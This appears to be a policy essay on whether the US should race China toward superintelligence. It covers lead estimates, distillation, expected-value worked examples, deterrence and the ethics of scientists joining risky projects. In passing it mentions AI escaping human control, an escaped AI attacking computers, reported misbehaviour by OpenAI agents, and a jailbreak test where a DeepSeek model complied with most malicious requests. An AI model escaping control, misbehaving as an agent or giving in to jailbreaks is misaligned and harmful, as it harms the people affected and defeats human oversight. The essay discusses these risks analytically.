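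Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

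An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as Beijing mistaking an escaped AI's attack on Chinese computers for an American operation. None of the announced measures limits how fast either country develops AI. They are also too recent and vague to show whether either government has changed its plans because of the other.

### How far behind China is

Amodei's condition makes the size of the American lead matter in practice. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, within a range of four to 14 months. Such estimates compare only models that outsiders can test, so they understate the progress of a country whose companies keep their best models to themselves.

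Suppose American companies lead China by seven months and China continues at full speed. If the American companies slowed to half speed, China would catch up in 14 months. At three-quarters speed, it would take 28 months. In both cases, the American companies would by then be seven months behind where they would have been at full speed. They could spread this delay over a shorter or longer period, but the total can't exceed their original lead unless they fall behind China.

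Amodei says in his first essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, the condition about China would allow only about half a year, unless China also slowed down or the United States increased its lead. Amodei wants to keep the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips, which might help preserve the lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes that doing this would probably require an agreement with China.

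The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, bears on that assumption. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

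Reuters examined Chinese developers' distillation of American models in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

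If the American official is right, a slowdown would reduce the American lead by less than Amodei's condition implies, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. If Chinese progress fell to three-quarters speed when American progress fell to half speed, the seven-month lead would last 28 months, and the extra time would double to 14 months. The pause in Anthropic's releases could have a similar effect, since nobody outside a company can easily distil a model it hasn't released. But if distillation is only one factor among several, Chinese companies may be able to keep advancing, and overtake American companies, without American models.

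American officials say both that China copies American AI models and that America must hurry to stay ahead. The more China's progress depends on copying, the weaker the case for hurrying, because a copier struggles to overtake the original. Evidence of copying does support stronger protection of American models.

A country could also lead in AI models without being more powerful than its rivals. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. To produce drones, for example, it needs factories, minerals, energy and trained people as well as good models. China might be ahead in some of these, while the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, according to available estimates. Sources define a data centre differently, however. To show that a lead would let one country dominate another, Amodei would have to identify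 a particular advantage, such as cyberattacks the other side can't stop, and explain why the other side couldn't soon match or counter it.

### Whether China wants the same thing

Two countries can compete hard over AI without racing to build the same thing, but at least some Chinese companies share American companies' goal of building AGI or superintelligence. Alibaba has a roadmap towards superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as the company's goal.

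The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, and it emphasizes applying AI in industry, science and public services. The plan is only modest evidence that officials in Beijing see goals other than superintelligence as worth pursuing, because a government can support wide use of AI while secretly trying to build superintelligence.

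Amodei's claim about Chinese carelessness needs separate evidence. China's statement about human control is easy to make, as are American companies' statements about their own caution. The incidents that prompted Amodei's first essay happened at American companies. Chinese companies may be even more careless, but to find out, the two governments would need to compare incidents and safety tests, which they could start doing through the new channel.

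### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could lead people to treat safety and consultation as delays and foreigners as enemies. It might also persuade the supposed rival to start racing, adding the dangers of a real race. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of the Chinese drive for superintelligence that Americans used to justify their own.

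The mechanism is plausible. In the late 1940s Soviet leaders strengthened their hydrogen bomb project because they overestimated an American one. Bauschard adds another danger, which doesn't require China to join the race. A March 2025 report by FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A lead that Washington considers a safety margin could therefore prompt Beijing to act sooner.

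Defenders of the race framing reply that the competition is real whatever people call it. Bauschard criticises the framing but concedes much of this, accepting that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues and that it needs drones and cyber defences that can counter China's. Chinese companies are also close enough behind to take customers from American ones, and they would have a commercial reason to catch up even if American politicians had never mentioned a race.

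Americans and Chinese are partly talking about different contests. Companies in both countries clearly compete for customers, and their governments compete for military advantage. The evidence is much weaker that the Chinese state is trying to be first to superintelligence, yet Americans who argue that they can't slow down rely mainly on that belief. Showing that American statements caused a race would also be difficult, because researchers would need records of Chinese decisions that changed in response, and those records are secret.

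Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. China's response to a pause would be better evidence of its aims than any speech, although Beijing might suspect a trick, as Sakharov thought Stalin's government would have done in 1950. American companies also lead by about seven months, so they could not wait long for a clear answer.

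## Whether a dangerous rival justifies taking the risk

People who accept a danger because of a rival usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A rival is pursuing the same technology.
2. The rival may succeed first.
3. The rival's success would be much worse than ours.
4. Going faster makes it less likely that the rival succeeds first.
5. The danger we add by going faster is smaller than the danger we avert.

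Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case of this kind in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. He also argues that a dictator who built superintelligence first could replace police and soldiers with robots that never rebel.

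Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted part of this argument. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said the objection that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed AI down was "absolutely correct".

### A worked example

Suppose a country values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If the rival wins, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The country can race, which carries a 20% risk of disaster if it wins, or take care, which lowers that risk to 5%. The rival has a 20% chance of winning if the country races and a 60% chance if it takes care.

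- **Racing** scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.72.
- **Taking care** scores (0.4 × 0.95 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.62.

On these figures the country should race. But suppose the rival is barely trying, and its chance of winning is 2% if the country races and 5% if the country takes care. Racing then scores 0.79 and taking care scores 0.92. Only the rival's chances have changed, so a government's belief about those chances can reverse the answer.

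If a government doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, racing is better in this example only if the government is at least 57% sure that the rival is close. The threshold is above 50% because the government loses more by racing against a rival that is barely trying (0.13) than by taking care against a close one (0.10).

### Whether the rival is racing and could win

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese government had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, but that the United States should assume it would face an all-out Chinese effort. Acting on this assumption could provoke such an effort, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country is much less likely to race if its rival holds back.

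An advocate of racing can reply that a rival government may hide its programme, and that proof could come too late. This is a good reason to prepare. The Allies were right to start research on the atomic bomb before they knew what Germany was doing. But a country can prepare to race without accepting the dangers of racing straight away, and it can use the time to find out what its rival is doing.

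Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what, because they think no such rival exists. Their argument leaves out the harder case of a rival that will probably race, which governments are more likely to face.

Even a determined rival may be unable to win. Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building more power stations and computing clusters than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. Evidence since then has weakened the forecast that China would build more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the overall American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one.

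Theft is harder to rule out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can stop the best-funded state spies. A country that stole a finished model could close most of the gap at once. Aschenbrenner shares this worry and wants American laboratories to lock down their secrets. Better security would protect the American lead whether or not the laboratories also sped up.

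### How much worse the rival's success would be

Anthropic's main argument against a Chinese lead in AI is that it could make repression easier. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and AI could remove that limit. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, objects that the company treats its beliefs about China as doctrine and ignores evidence against them.

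Several writers question how much an American victory would differ from a Chinese one. *China won't win the AI race* notes that some people fear the United States could also use AI to concentrate power, through automated surveillance and armed robots. Rendall and colleagues also point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner's own argument partly supports this fear, because he writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. Defenders of racing can answer that elections and courts make this less likely in a democracy. That is a reason to prefer an American victory, but it doesn't show how strong the preference should be.

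*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* suggests that a future run by the Chinese Communist Party might still give most beings a reasonable life, but would miss the much greater value that continued moral progress could bring. The figure of 0.5 in the example fits this view.

That figure also implies that a disaster is only twice as bad as a safe victory for the rival. With a close rival, taking care becomes the better choice once a disaster is more than about 5.3 times as bad, which is the same as valuing the rival's success above 0.81. Someone who expects a disaster to kill everyone may well think it far more than 5.3 times as bad as living in a world led by China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their payoff tables, so their case against racing may be stronger than it appears from their numbers.

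Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Whether a dangerous rival justifies taking the risk depends on whose interests count. An American official may value a Chinese victory at 0.2, while someone in Brazil may see little difference between an American and a Chinese victory and value both at 0.8. A global disaster would harm both people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore separate the claim that racing is in a country's own interest from the claim that racing is morally right. The moral claim, they argue, requires that the country's victory be much better for the whole world.

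*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises a similar objection to an imagined company that mistreats a computer emulation of a human brain and defends this as a lesser evil than losing to its competitors. The paper replies that many atrocities began with people harming outsiders for the good of their own group, so such arguments should have to meet a very high standard. A government that exposes other countries to a disaster to win a race should have to meet the same standard.

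In the example, the rival's carelessness matters less than people might expect. Racing is better by 0.10 if the rival's risk of disaster is 20%, by 0.14 if it is 40%, and still by 0.07 if it is only 5%.

Anthropic gives evidence that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test result shows that the model was easier to misuse, but not that its makers were more likely to lose control of it.

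A country that fears a careless rival can also help it be more careful. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Whether going faster keeps the rival from winning

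A developer that rushes may not finish sooner. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months by October 2026, and that the company had told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. But this is one company's experience, and nobody knows how fast it would have advanced had it been more careful.

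Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, the American laboratory could slow to roughly half speed and still keep pace. One reason for doubt is that the large American advantage in computing power has so far produced a lead of only about seven months. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research.

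Many precautions would also barely slow America down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If this means losing 2% of American computing power, a tenfold advantage over China would shrink to 9.8 times. The estimate doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown like the one Amodei now wants, which would set America back much more.

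A country can also hold its rival back without taking more risks itself. Anthropic thinks tighter chip export controls and measures against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Suppose such measures cut the rival's chance of beating a careful country from 60% to 40%. Taking care would then score 0.73, slightly more than the 0.72 for racing. So a country that fears its rival may do better to guard its secrets and chips than to cut its own safety tests.

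So far the example assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the country does. Suppose instead that it responds to racing by cutting its own safety, which doubles its risk of disaster to 40%. If this didn't make it any faster, racing would still score 0.70. But the rival would be cutting safety to go faster, and if that raised its chance of winning from 20% to 50%, racing would score only 0.55. The rival might also match the country's care, which would lower its risk to 5% and its chance of winning to 20%.

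| | Rival does not respond | Rival responds in kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Country races** | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| **Country takes care** | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The country now does much better by taking care, as long as its rival would do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change their payoff table similarly. They think cooperation would reduce several dangers at once, so they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 and keep the value of racing alone at 3, which makes the situation a stag hunt.

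Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement is very unlikely to last. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, a country that secretly broke an agreement could gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months were enough.

Much of the disagreement is about how large a lead must be to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest numbering the levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If a decisive lead takes years to build, the other side has time to notice cheating on an agreement and respond. If it takes months, agreements are fragile, but countries are also unlikely to be able to race carefully.

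Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence instead. Under their plan, each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that neared superintelligence, first with covert operations and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but are unsure whether it would be worth the danger. A state could mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project and attack it. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually let a project do without large, visible data centres.

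### Whether racing adds less danger than it averts

Aschenbrenner thinks a close race would be the most dangerous situation, because neither side would dare to slow down. He wants the United States to build a lead of about two years and then use part of it to make AI safer, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

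Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan can work only if China lets the United States pull ahead without starting a war and the American government wants to spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", wants to do so. Aschenbrenner himself expects both sides to be strongly tempted to strike first.

If the United States led by about seven months, a six-month delay would leave it only one month ahead. An advocate of racing could conclude that the country must first build a bigger lead, but the same reasoning could justify postponing the delay again and again. A government that sincerely planned to slow down later would need to decide in advance how large a lead was enough.

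Racing also makes safety work harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Safety tests are of little use to a company that would fall too far behind if it stopped when a model failed one. Advocates of racing reply that researchers need powerful AI to learn how to control it, and that AI can do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this for the sake of argument, but say it doesn't help much with social problems, because passing laws and negotiating with other governments take time however good the AI is.

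Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that starts a race to superintelligence may lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. The risk of losing control makes this race unlike earlier arms races, because the winner may be no better off than the loser. Bauschard finds Amodei's essay inconsistent on this risk, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will obey whichever government has it.

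Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares the situation to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates. Each city fears that its enemies will get a horse full of treasure first, but the horses may be full of enemy soldiers. Pulling in a horse isn't necessarily wise just because other cities are doing it. Grace argues that people can behave as if they were in a race even when going fast isn't in their own interest.

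Grace's comparison shows that a government needs its own estimate of the risk of disaster, and can't infer from its rival's haste that the risk is acceptable. Racing could still be the right choice, just as a city might reasonably take the chance if most horses held treasure. In the worked example, with a close rival that doesn't respond, racing is better than taking care until the risk of disaster from racing passes about 33%.

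### "Someone else will do it anyway"

A scientist who works on a dangerous technology may argue that someone else would do the work anyway. This argument doesn't depend on there being a dangerous rival, since the other person may be another applicant for the same job.

Companies use a version of this argument too. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This may be true if every company in the democracies stopped. If only Anthropic stopped, its customers and staff would mostly go to other American companies. To justify its own work, Anthropic has to show that it is better than those companies, which is harder than showing that it is better than the Chinese government.

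A scientist who claims that joining a project makes no difference, because someone else would take the job, is often partly right. Suppose the scientist would bring the project forward by ten days, and the next-best applicant would bring it forward by eight. By taking the job, the scientist speeds up the project by only two days. But if the laboratory can't find anyone else, the difference is the full ten days. The most talented scientists are the hardest to replace, so the claim is weakest for them.

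One scientist's refusal may make no difference to whether a project goes ahead, even if many refusals together would stop it. Suppose a project needs at least 50 of the 100 people who could do the work. It goes ahead if only a few refuse, but stops if 51 do. Someone who has no idea how many of the others will refuse, and thinks every number from 0 to 99 equally likely, has a 1% chance of making the deciding refusal. That is a small chance of a very large effect. In practice the chance is usually much smaller, because few people refuse.

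*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* points out that companies' use of this argument is self-fulfilling, because they would have much less reason to race if they all ignored it. The paper adds that the leading company has a special duty not to contribute to a dangerous race. Karpf also argues that no particular future for AI is inevitable, because laws and investors' money influence what companies build.

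A scientist who is easy to replace may still be responsible for the work. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do more of the research. Taking the job seems right if it is judged only by its results. Williams thought this judgement ignored the special responsibility people have for their own actions, as opposed to other people's.

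Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, showed in 1975 how people can overlook a harm when they consider only their own part in it. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one bean from every villager's bowl of 100. No single theft makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover's example fits a large research project better than George's does, because hundreds of people each make a small contribution.

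Some scientists stay because they hope to make the project safer. To judge whether this is worthwhile, they have to compare how much their influence lowers the risk with how much their work raises it by speeding up the project. Suppose the scientist who speeds up the project by two days also has a 1% chance of persuading its leaders to take a precaution that cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 15%. This lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points on average. If each month of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, finishing two days sooner raises it by about 0.07 points. Staying then does slightly more harm than good, though a 2% chance of persuading the leaders would reverse the result.

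Nobody can know these figures precisely, and a person with a good salary, shares in the company and friends at work has reasons to guess in favour of staying. People can also be biased towards leaving, because it can make them feel innocent even if it makes nobody safer. A resignation does the most good if it slows the work or gives the public information it lacked, as Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic was meant to do.

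A scientist who joins a project because of a rival can guard against some of this bias by writing down at the start what news about the rival would be a reason to leave. The news about Germany was such a reason for Rotblat.
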